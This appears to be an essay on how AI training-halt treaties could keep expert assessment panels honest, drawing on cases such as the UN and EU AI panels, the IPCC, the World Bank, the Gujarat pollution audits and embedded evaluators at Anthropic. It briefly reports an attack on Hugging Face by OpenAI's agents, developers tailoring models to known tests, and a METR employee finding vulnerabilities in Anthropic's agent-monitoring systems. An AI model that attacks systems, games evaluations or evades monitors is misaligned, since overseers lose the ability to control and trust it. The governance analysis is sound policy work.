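Most of these models assume that the assessor knows each party's bias. With AI, the assessor may not even know the direction of the bias, because a leader may want a halt for everyone to come early but a halt for itself alone to come late, and may have a secret model that changes its position. A wrong guess can let one party manipulate the result when the assessor uses two experts to check each other. Suppose the assessor thinks the rival's bias is 0.1, but it is actually 0.2. When the true danger is 0.5, the rival wants a response of 0.7. Under the assessor's rule, a report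 of 0.7 is just high enough to overrule the developer's honest report, so the rival gets the response it wants.

The parties would also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make them more honest. In the first example, a developer that the assessor fully believes can gain 0.010 by understating the danger once. If the assessor then finds out and accepts only rough reports from it, the developer loses 0.031 on every later report. The developer does better by being honest if it gives each report at least a quarter as much weight as the one before. But if understating the danger at a decisive moment were worth 20 times as much, it would have to give each report at least 87% as much weight as the one before. The assessor also has to discover the lie soon enough for the punishment to matter.

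Future punishment may be less of a deterrent between states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which assumes that other states will still be able to respond. If a country expected one more training run to give it a lasting advantage, it would have little reason to protect its reputation for honest reports. Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change when its leaders change or its power grows, so years of honesty may not show what it would do if it expected such an advantage.

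Finally, assessors can test AI models themselves, whereas the receiver in these theoretical models has to rely on what the sender provides. But a weak test may do little if the developer knows about it. In the earlier example, where the developer designs its own test, the assessor might add a second test that catches half of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The developer can then loosen its own test to pass six in seven dangerous models. Of the 60 dangerous models that pass, the assessor catches 30 and clears the other 30, the same number that got clearance without the second test.

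If the assessor's test caught 80% of dangerous models, the developer could no longer compensate by loosening its own test, because only 14 dangerous models would get through even if the developer's test passed everything. The assessor could also keep the details of its test secret, so that the developer wouldn't know how much to loosen its own.

Even a good test leaves some doubt about a model that passes. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the results of dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound on what models can do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that a regulator without direct access to a model has to judge it from a finite set of test questions, while the developer knows how the model was built. Assessors would therefore still want evidence from the developer.

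Occasional checks can make that evidence more reliable. If assessors have a 10% chance of discovering that a developer has understated a danger, the penalty must be at least nine times what the developer would gain by escaping detection to deter this. At a 50% chance, a penalty equal to the gain is enough. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies to banks that game their stress tests, and leaves it to economists to work out when regulators should inspect them and what to look for. The two-expert example suggests starting with the models on which a developer and its rival disagree.

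## How states and firms gain influence over assessment panels

The theory of biased experts assumes that assessors want the right answer. A party that can choose, pay or frighten the assessors has less need to mislead them. If its influence lasts, the assessors become captured, meaning they serve the interests of a party they are meant to judge.

### Choosing and rejecting members

Suppose nine experts decide by majority whether a model has crossed the threshold for halting training. If it has, each honest expert has a 70% chance of recognizing it, independently of the others. The developer's government fills some of the seats with people who will always vote no.

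| Seats filled with loyalists | Chance that the panel recognizes a real crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 42% |

A government that can veto candidates can influence a panel even if no member is loyal to it. Suppose candidates differ in how much danger they would tolerate before voting for a halt, with cutoffs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the panel decides as its median member would. The median cutoff is normally about 0.5. If one country rejects the most cautious third of the candidates, it rises to about 0.67. If a rival also rejects the most tolerant third of the original pool, it returns to 0.5. Vetoes therefore do less harm when both sides have them, although the panel loses the most cautious and most tolerant candidates, some of whom may be right.

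Outsiders can look up the past jobs and statements of anyone appointed to a panel, but they can't tell that a candidate was vetoed unless someone publishes the shortlist.

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first global scientific body on the subject. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its membership at 40, with each member serving for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

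Diplomats changed the nomination rule several times. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) gave "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments and limited membership only by nationality. In July, a United Nations (2025) draft dropped government nominations and limited membership only by affiliation. The final text restored the nominations and included both limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for the developing countries, reports that those countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations, while richer ones opposed any channel for government influence.

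The limits keep any one country or company to 5% of the seats, but they do not stop allies from acting together. Ten allied countries could in principle hold half the seats.

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote, but the United States demanded a vote on the list of members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2 on February 12, 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the United States also called the selection process "nontransparent" and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two of the nominees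 were from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

Ukraine complained that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. But governments voted on all 40 nominees at once, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert without voting against the other 39.

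The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in a preliminary report on July 1 that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On September 21, the panel published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping the attack was "no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The panel's willingness to publish such a critical brief is some evidence that those companies do not control it.

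A finding by this panel could not stop anyone from training a model. Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) explains that the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The founding resolution also limits the panel to existing research and non-military AI, and gives it no right to examine a company's models.

### Replacing the chair

A panel's chair can influence a finding by deciding who writes the first draft, which evidence the panel discusses and when the discussion ends. The best-known attempt to remove a chair targeted Robert Watson, the scientist who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

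On February 6, 2001, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol sent the White House a memo asking, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" (Climate Files, *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*). He also asked whether three officials from the previous administration had lost their positions of influence, and recommended two skeptics of mainstream climate science for posts managing American participation. The New York Times reported that Randol accused Watson of leaking drafts to further a "personal agenda".

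The Bush administration declined to renominate Robert Watson as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In April 2002, governments elected the Indian energy economist Rajendra Pachauri by 76 votes to 49, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). Delegates told the magazine that the United States wanted better relations with India and credit for supporting a developing country. Most important, they said, it expected the IPCC to have less influence in American politics without an American chair. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) alleges that oil and power company lobbyists worked with oil-exporting countries in Geneva to gather votes. NRDC is an environmental group that had campaigned against the administration's policies, and the document is a press release.

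ExxonMobil asked for Watson's removal in the memo, and the American government helped bring it about 14 months later. The memo doesn't prove that the government acted because of ExxonMobil's request. Japan and many developing countries also wanted a new chair, and India had nominated Pachauri in September 2001. A minister in Britain, which had backed Watson, told Parliament that Pachauri was "also well respected" (Hansard, 2002).

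The change of chair did not soften the panel's conclusions. Lewis noted at the time that Pachauri, like Watson, took a strong line on emissions, and the IPCC's next major report, in 2007, called global warming "unequivocal". Hundreds of scientists write those reports over several years, and a chair would probably have more influence over a panel of nine that had to reach a finding in two weeks.

### Running the panel's office

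The EU AI Act's scientific panel is better protected from companies than the UN panel, but it depends more on the government it advises. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Each country in the European Economic Area gets one to three seats if it has suitable applicants, and at least four fifths of the members must come from the area. During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

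The Commission appoints the panel's chair on the members' recommendation and assigns experts to tasks. Its AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service. The secretariat identifies conflicts of interest, and the panel needs its agreement to adopt rules of procedure. If the AI Office wanted to avoid a confrontation with Washington, it could therefore slow the panel down without dismissing anyone.

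The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a risk at EU level. It needs a majority of all members, or 31 on a panel of 60. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). But the European Commission's regulation lets the AI Office close an alert without taking any of these steps. The office has two weeks to decide, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel provides it. A third of the members can also ask for a developer's documents, but the office can refuse.

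The EU panel's members took up their posts in June 2026. After a special meeting on October 9, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Like the UN panel, the EU panel cannot order a halt, and it cannot make the AI Office act on its warnings.

Signs of interference by a secretariat appear mostly in drafts, calendars and refused requests. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the Commission can withhold the panel's opinions from the public if they would reveal trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". That exception could easily cover a finding about a European company's model.

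Governments tried to limit the UN's control over its scientific panel on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted several agencies to share the work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the secretariat nevertheless sits within that office. They want a firewall between the secretariat and the office because the office has its own policy agenda.

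### Paying for the work and granting access

A donor can influence a panel by paying for work on some questions and not others, without asking for a particular result. For example, a government whose companies keep their best models private might fund a study of downloadable models. The study could be accurate, but it would leave the panel less time to assess those companies' models.

Payments are easy to trace if the panel publishes them in detail. The UN panel relies on voluntary contributions, and its preliminary report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report omits the amounts, any conditions, and declarations of members' interests, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture. They recommend pooling contributions so that nobody can match one government's money to one report.

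The Commission pays experts on the EU panel for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so they have less incentive to raise alerts. An expert who suspects that a model is dangerous would have to gather the evidence unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues.

Companies can gain similar influence over assessors who need access to their models. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation, as METR does with Anthropic, may worry that a harsh report will end its access. Even if every evaluator ignores that worry, the developer can still choose whom to invite back. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict, and each year developers renew access for every lenient evaluator but only half of the strict ones. After three years, only one in nine evaluators with access would be strict, even if none had changed a finding. Outsiders could detect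 this from the list of evaluators who lost access, but they rarely see it. The problem would largely disappear if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluators.

Panels that never test a model depend on developers for evidence too. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns in its report about developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

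### Approving the summary line by line

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while scientists keep control of the full reports. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the conclusions later, but it also lets governments remove or soften whatever embarrasses them. In 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept the data.

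Changing a few words in a panel's summary could decide whether training halts. Suppose the rule requires a halt when a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the experts write that a model "gives non-experts substantial help". If a government gets this changed to "may give some help" in the summary, the finding no longer triggers a halt. Anyone can detect the edit by comparing the summary with the full report, if the panel publishes both.

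The UN resolution doesn't require governments to approve the panel's reports, but Tucker and colleagues think it is unclear whether governments will filter the reports in some other way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of 40 governments and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The council would give governments a place to argue about policy, but a halt treaty would still have to specify which body's wording counts.

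### How World Bank staff changed China's score

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021, the law firm WilmerHale reported on an investigation into irregular data in two editions. The earlier edition came out in October 2017, when the bank's managers were negotiating a capital increase and needed the support of large members, including China.

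Romer, in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, sets out the steps, mostly from WilmerHale's findings. (Paul Romer is a former chief economist of the bank who had already warned that people could manipulate the rankings.)

1. A draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The bank president's office asked what staff planned to do about China's complaints.
2. Staff calculated that combining China's data with Hong Kong's would raise it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected this.
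3. Staff tried scoring each country by its best city. China's competitors gained too, so its rank didn't improve.
4. Working with an adviser to Georgieva, staff reopened the raw data and raised three of China's scores. China returned to 78th.

The scores were for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes, according to Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Georgieva later thanked a senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". CFO reports that he took this to mean not angering China during the negotiations. In 2018, the bank announced a $13 billion capital increase that raised China's shareholding from 4.68% to 6.01%, according to Reuters in Taiwan News.

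Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the case and concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The adviser also denied involvement, but WilmerHale had emails and building access records that contradicted him.

Readers of the published report would have had little reason for suspicion, because China's rank was the same as the year before. Checking the formula would not have helped them, because staff had changed the data that went into it. Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, 32 months after publication. An official who wanted to keep an AI model below a trigger could likewise change a few component scores.

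The case also shows that a member state may be able to influence an assessment without giving an order. According to WilmerHale, the pressure on staff came from managers who wanted China's goodwill. A treaty body that depended on the United States and China for most of its budget would be open to the same pressure.

### Aid and whaling votes

A country can also influence a decision by changing who takes part in it. The International Whaling Commission has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, and lifting the ban would take three quarters of the votes. Any country can join, even one with no whalers or coastline. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to persuade small countries to join and vote with it. Japan has denied buying votes, although a senior official in its fisheries agency said in 2001 that aid was one of Japan's tools for winning support.

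*Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolšak, 2007) and *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Strand and Tuman, 2012) both found statistical links between Japanese aid and votes for Japan's position in the International Whaling Commission. These links don't prove that Japan bought votes. A small island state that depends on fishing may receive fisheries aid and also sympathize with whalers, and Japan may give more aid to friendly countries. Opponents of whaling also recruited new members before the 1982 vote for the ban.

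In 2006, Japan's side won a vote in the International Whaling Commission by 33 to 32 on a declaration that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because Japan's side was far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban. The same 33 votes would have been enough in a body that made findings by simple majority. Aid budgets and voting records are public, so researchers can look for a link between aid and votes, but they can rarely prove why a particular government voted as it did.

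### The shortage of independent experts

Most of the people who know frontier models best either build them or test them under contract with the companies that do. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that industry also funds much of academic AI research. Governments have few experts of their own. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before it gained its new powers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, as a member of the EU panel too, which suggests that governments often turn to the same people. It also lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI.

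Having worked for a company can make an expert more critical of it or more sympathetic to it. The prospect of a future job is harder to guard against. The EU regulation bars experts from having ties to AI companies during their term but sets no waiting period afterwards. A panelist who hopes to work at a leading laboratory may give its model the benefit of the doubt in a close case, perhaps without realizing it, and the only visible sign is the new job, which comes after the panel's finding.

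*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the EU should eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. It also quotes an American official's complaint that a "truly neutral academic expert" is increasingly rare in several fields. If that is true of AI, a strict ban on conflicts of interest could exclude many of the people able to judge a frontier model. But the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* recognizes that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

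Whether banning insiders from a panel makes its findings more accurate depends on what kind of mistakes the outsiders make. Suppose an outsider's estimate of a model's danger is typically off by 8 points in either direction. An insider's is typically off by only 4, but is also 5 points too low on average. The expected squared error is 64 for the outsider and 41 for the insider, so a single insider is more accurate than a single outsider. If nine people average their estimates, the random errors mostly cancel but the bias remains, so the expected squared error falls to about 7 for outsiders and 27 for insiders.

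That result assumes that the outsiders make independent mistakes. If they all lack the same information about the model, they may be wrong in the same direction. When this shared error accounts for 36 of a single outsider's expected squared error of 64, a panel of nine outsiders has an expected squared error of about 39, and the insiders are again more accurate. A treaty that bars company experts therefore has to give the remaining panelists access to the developer's records.

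A panel can also hear company experts as witnesses without giving them a vote. The EU panel may hold a hearing with interested parties if at least three members ask for one, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. But witnesses can leave things out, so a panel needs at least a few members who have worked with frontier models recently enough to notice omissions.

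## Rotation, random assignment and published reasons as safeguards

If a party can capture assessors by choosing them, paying them or controlling their access, a treaty could take away those powers. The best test of this idea was in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then checked whether the auditors' reports were true.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

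Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 factories. About half of them, which the researchers picked at random, got a new system with four features:

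- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

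Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely placed a factory within the legal limit. For fine particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories complied, but the remeasurements showed that only 41% did. Auditors tended to invent readings just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These factories had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment.

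Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so their incentives affected their reports, not just their character. But the new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the remeasurements.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four features, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped on its own. They also argue that the features depend on each other, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and well-paid auditors can still take bribes if nobody rechecks their results.

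### Few evaluators and few developers

A central fund would be the easiest feature to copy in a halt treaty. Developers could pay a fixed levy into it, and the fund could pay evaluators regardless of what they found.

Rechecks are harder to apply to AI. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but one team may elicit much more ability from an AI model than another. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A low score might therefore come from a lenient evaluator or an unskilled one. A treaty could address this by paying evaluators a bonus for each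 dangerous ability they find that a second team can reproduce, since a success that others can repeat is much better evidence than a failure to find an ability.

The small number of frontier models also weakens random rechecks. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 factories a year. If each factory had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team that audited all 15 had a 96% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an evaluator that assessed two frontier models a year would have only a 36% chance. But with so few models, assessors could recheck every one that scored near the trigger.

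The same shortage weakens random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose a treaty has three evaluation organizations with ten staff each, and one organization is lenient. A developer that submits three models a year, each to an organization chosen at random, has a 70% chance of drawing the lenient one at least once. It could also befriend all three fairly easily. Drawing individuals instead of organizations would help. A team of five drawn at random from all 30 evaluators, ten of them lenient, would have a lenient majority only 19% of the time, compared with 33% when a whole organization is drawn.

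Evaluators assigned at random to rival developers could also carry secrets between them, which was less of a problem with textile factories. The auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could clean up for the day. An AI developer that knows the test date can also prepare a special version of its model.

### Rotating the assessors

Rotation is meant to replace auditors before they become too friendly with the companies they audit. Gujarat already had a rule on paper that barred an audit firm from serving the same factory more than three years in a row. The rule wasn't enough because factories still chose their auditors, so an auditor who had to leave one factory wanted a reputation for leniency to get hired by the next.

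Research on rotating financial auditors has found mixed results. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. South Korea required rotation from 2006 to 2010, and Kwon, Lim and Simnett found in 2014 that it raised fees without significantly changing quality. In a 2003 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, most large accounting firms expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20% more than later years. These firms stood to lose clients under a rotation rule, so they may have exaggerated.

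Rotating the person in charge of an audit seems to work better than replacing the whole audit firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied Chinese rules that require lead auditors to rotate, and reported in 2014 that auditors required more corrections to draft accounts in the departing auditor's last year and the successor's first. Auditors are probably more careful when they know a successor will soon look at the same books.

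Alternating between two assessors can also reveal which is more lenient. Federal and state examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at many American banks with state charters. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners. A treaty could alternate two testing bodies, although they would have to test several models before leniency could be told from chance.

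AI assessors would need time to learn a developer's tools, records and test systems. If that takes four months, an assessor with a one-year term spends a third of it learning, compared with a ninth of a three-year term. Rotation wastes less of an assessor's knowledge of particular models, because that goes out of date within months anyway. But a veteran also has knowledge that lasts, such as where the company keeps its test logs and which of its past explanations turned out to be wrong.

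One compromise is to replace a third of a nine-member panel each year, so that six members always have at least a year's experience. If terms were nonrenewable, the appointing government couldn't threaten to deny a member another term. Over ten years, such a panel would need about 30 experts, while one-year terms would require 90. There may not be 90 independent people who understand frontier models, and every extra appointment gives governments another chance to choose a loyalist.

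### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Publishing a panel's discussions might discourage members from favoring a government or company, but it might also make them afraid to disagree. Evidence about both effects comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its members had believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings, but in October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts going back to the 1970s. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, and later decided to publish transcripts of new meetings after five years.

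In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to measure what members talked about before and after the change. Interest in the economy's condition varies from year to year, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they looked at whether newer members, who still had a reputation to make, changed more than experienced ones.

The newer members came better prepared, using more numbers and covering more topics when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But in the policy debate that followed, which leaves less room for prepared remarks, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language of dissent. Hansen and colleagues also measured members' influence by whether others later took up their topics. Newer members became more influential by this measure, especially with Greenspan, so the researchers judged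 the gain from preparation at least as important as the loss from conformity.

Conformity could do more damage on a small panel that votes yes or no. If the nine experts on the earlier panel each have a 70% chance of recognizing a real crossing and judge independently, a majority recognizes it 90% of the time. If four newcomers copy the chair, those five votes form a majority, and the figure falls to 70%. A treaty could keep most of the benefit of preparation by having each member write down an estimate and the reasons for it before the discussion starts.

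Formal dissents also became rarer at the Federal Reserve, but only among governors. The committee consists of governors, whom the US president nominates, and the presidents of regional reserve banks. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors dissented 208 times from 1957 to 2013, but only four times in the last 20 of those years. Regional presidents dissented 72 times in the same 20 years. The committee had published its votes long before 1993, so publishing transcripts may not have caused the decline. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting, in conversations that aren't transcribed.

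### Names, votes, reasons and dissents

| What the panel publishes | What outsiders can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Their employers, funding and past statements | Lobbying and threats |
| Each member's vote | Whether members favor their own countries | A government can confirm that a member obeyed it |
| Reasons | Whether rivals face the same standard | Disclosure of technical secrets |
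| Dissents | How strong the evidence was | The losing party uses them to reject the finding |
| Test questions | Whether the test was fair | Developers train their models on them |

Published reasons are probably the most useful of the three safeguards. If the panel explains in March that a high score on a virology exam was not enough to halt country A's training, it will have to justify halting country B's in June over the same score. Outsiders could not compare the two decisions this way if the panel published only its votes.

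Individual votes are more dangerous to publish. A government that bribes or threatens a panelist wants proof that it got what it paid for, and a secret ballot denies it that proof. The World Trade Organization's appeals body kept its members' individual opinions anonymous for a similar reason. An AI panel could publish the vote count, the reasons and unsigned dissents immediately, and attach names a few years later. (On a panel with one Chinese and one American member, though, readers could often guess who wrote an unsigned dissent.)

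Test questions may have to stay secret for as long as assessors use them, because a developer that had them could train its model to fail, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. But secrecy also makes an unfair test harder to detect. One solution is to let experts from both rivals inspect 50 of 500 questions, chosen at random, and then retire those 50. If a tenth of the 500 were flawed, the chance that all 50 were sound would be less than 1%, though the experts would still need to recognize the flaws.

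### Evaluators inside Anthropic

A panel that reads only what a developer submits can miss a lot. Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators inside each frontier AI company. They would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models.

The first team, six people from METR, started at Anthropic in October. They have company equipment, desks in the office and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture, a consulting company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

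Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, and the company redacted METR's November study heavily.

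Donors fund METR's work. In August, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it "significant free tokens" to use their models. Free tokens tie METR to the companies much less than a fee would, though replacing them could be expensive.

Accenture has closer financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. If Anthropic's investment pays for Accenture's evaluations, the arrangement would resemble the old system in Gujarat,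 where factories chose and paid their auditors.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR has since published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. But the objection about authority still holds, because no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

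Access helps evaluators find problems. Earlier in the year, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The employee probably would not have found them by reading a risk report.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot dismiss them, yet some became too deferential.

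After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners deferred too much to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Examiners depended on the banks for information, and some thought they would get less of it if they were confrontational. One person told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks.

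The New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, in May 2012 after seven months in the job. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. In 2014, journalists published secret recordings in which her colleagues discussed how to raise concerns about a Goldman deal without seeming too aggressive.

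Removing examiners can be worse, though. In 1983, the office that supervised savings banks in one southern region moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its examiners left. Kandrac and Schlusche later found that, as a result, the region's savings banks were examined less often, took more risks and failed more often. So embedded evaluators should be protected from the company rather than kept out.

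The treaty could have embedded evaluators collect test logs and interview staff, then leave the finding to a panel that never worked inside the company. It could also rotate the embedded team's leader and keep the rest of its staff, as the Chinese audit rules do. American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for a year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule for AI evaluators would matter even more, because leading laboratories can pay far more than a nonprofit.

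METR can tell the public if a company puts pressure on it, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, whose ratings are normally confidential. Under a halt treaty, evaluators would need to keep that right, and the treaty body rather than the developer should decide which redactions are necessary.

### Panels with members from both rivals

A treaty could let each rival name some of the panel's experts, rather than seek only neutral ones. In theory, two experts with opposite biases can keep each other honest. Their votes can also cancel out, leaving the decision to the neutral members.

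Suppose again that each neutral member has a 70% chance of recognizing a real crossing. The developer's government names members who always vote no, and its rival names an equal number who always vote yes.

| Members from each rival | Neutral members | Chance of recognizing a real crossing | Chance if the developer's government also captures one neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 81% |
| 1 | 7 | 87% | 74% |
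| 2 | 5 | 84% | 65% |
| 3 | 3 | 78% | 49% |

Even the last panel is much better than one on which the developer's government names three members and its rival names none. That one-sided panel would recognize only 42% of crossings. But when only three members are neutral, a government can do serious damage by winning over just one of them. One member from each rival is enough for both sides' arguments to be heard, and it leaves seven seats for people with less at stake.

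National members nearly always take their own country's side. At the International Court of Justice, a state in a dispute can name a temporary judge if none of the permanent judges is its citizen. Posner and de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges there voted for their own country about 90% of the time. A vote against a judge's own country is therefore unusually persuasive. Beijing would find it hard to dismiss a Chinese panelist as biased for agreeing that a Chinese model had crossed the trigger.

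The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, has three members from each country and three from elsewhere. In 1984, two Iranian judges physically attacked one of the neutral members, Nils Mångård of Sweden, whom Iran had accused of favoring the Americans. The tribunal suspended its work until Iran replaced the two judges. It later resolved nearly all of its roughly 3,900 claims, partly because the agreement that created it had set aside $1 billion of Iran's frozen money to pay successful American claimants. Iran therefore could not avoid paying them just by refusing to cooperate.

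Rivals on an AI panel would probably fight hardest over who counts as neutral. A country without frontier developers may still depend on American chips or Chinese investment. If the rivals cannot agree on names, each could strike a limited number from a public list, and a lottery could fill the neutral seats from the names left. This would stop either rival from choosing a friendly neutral, but both would risk getting members they disliked.

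## Delaying or blocking a finding

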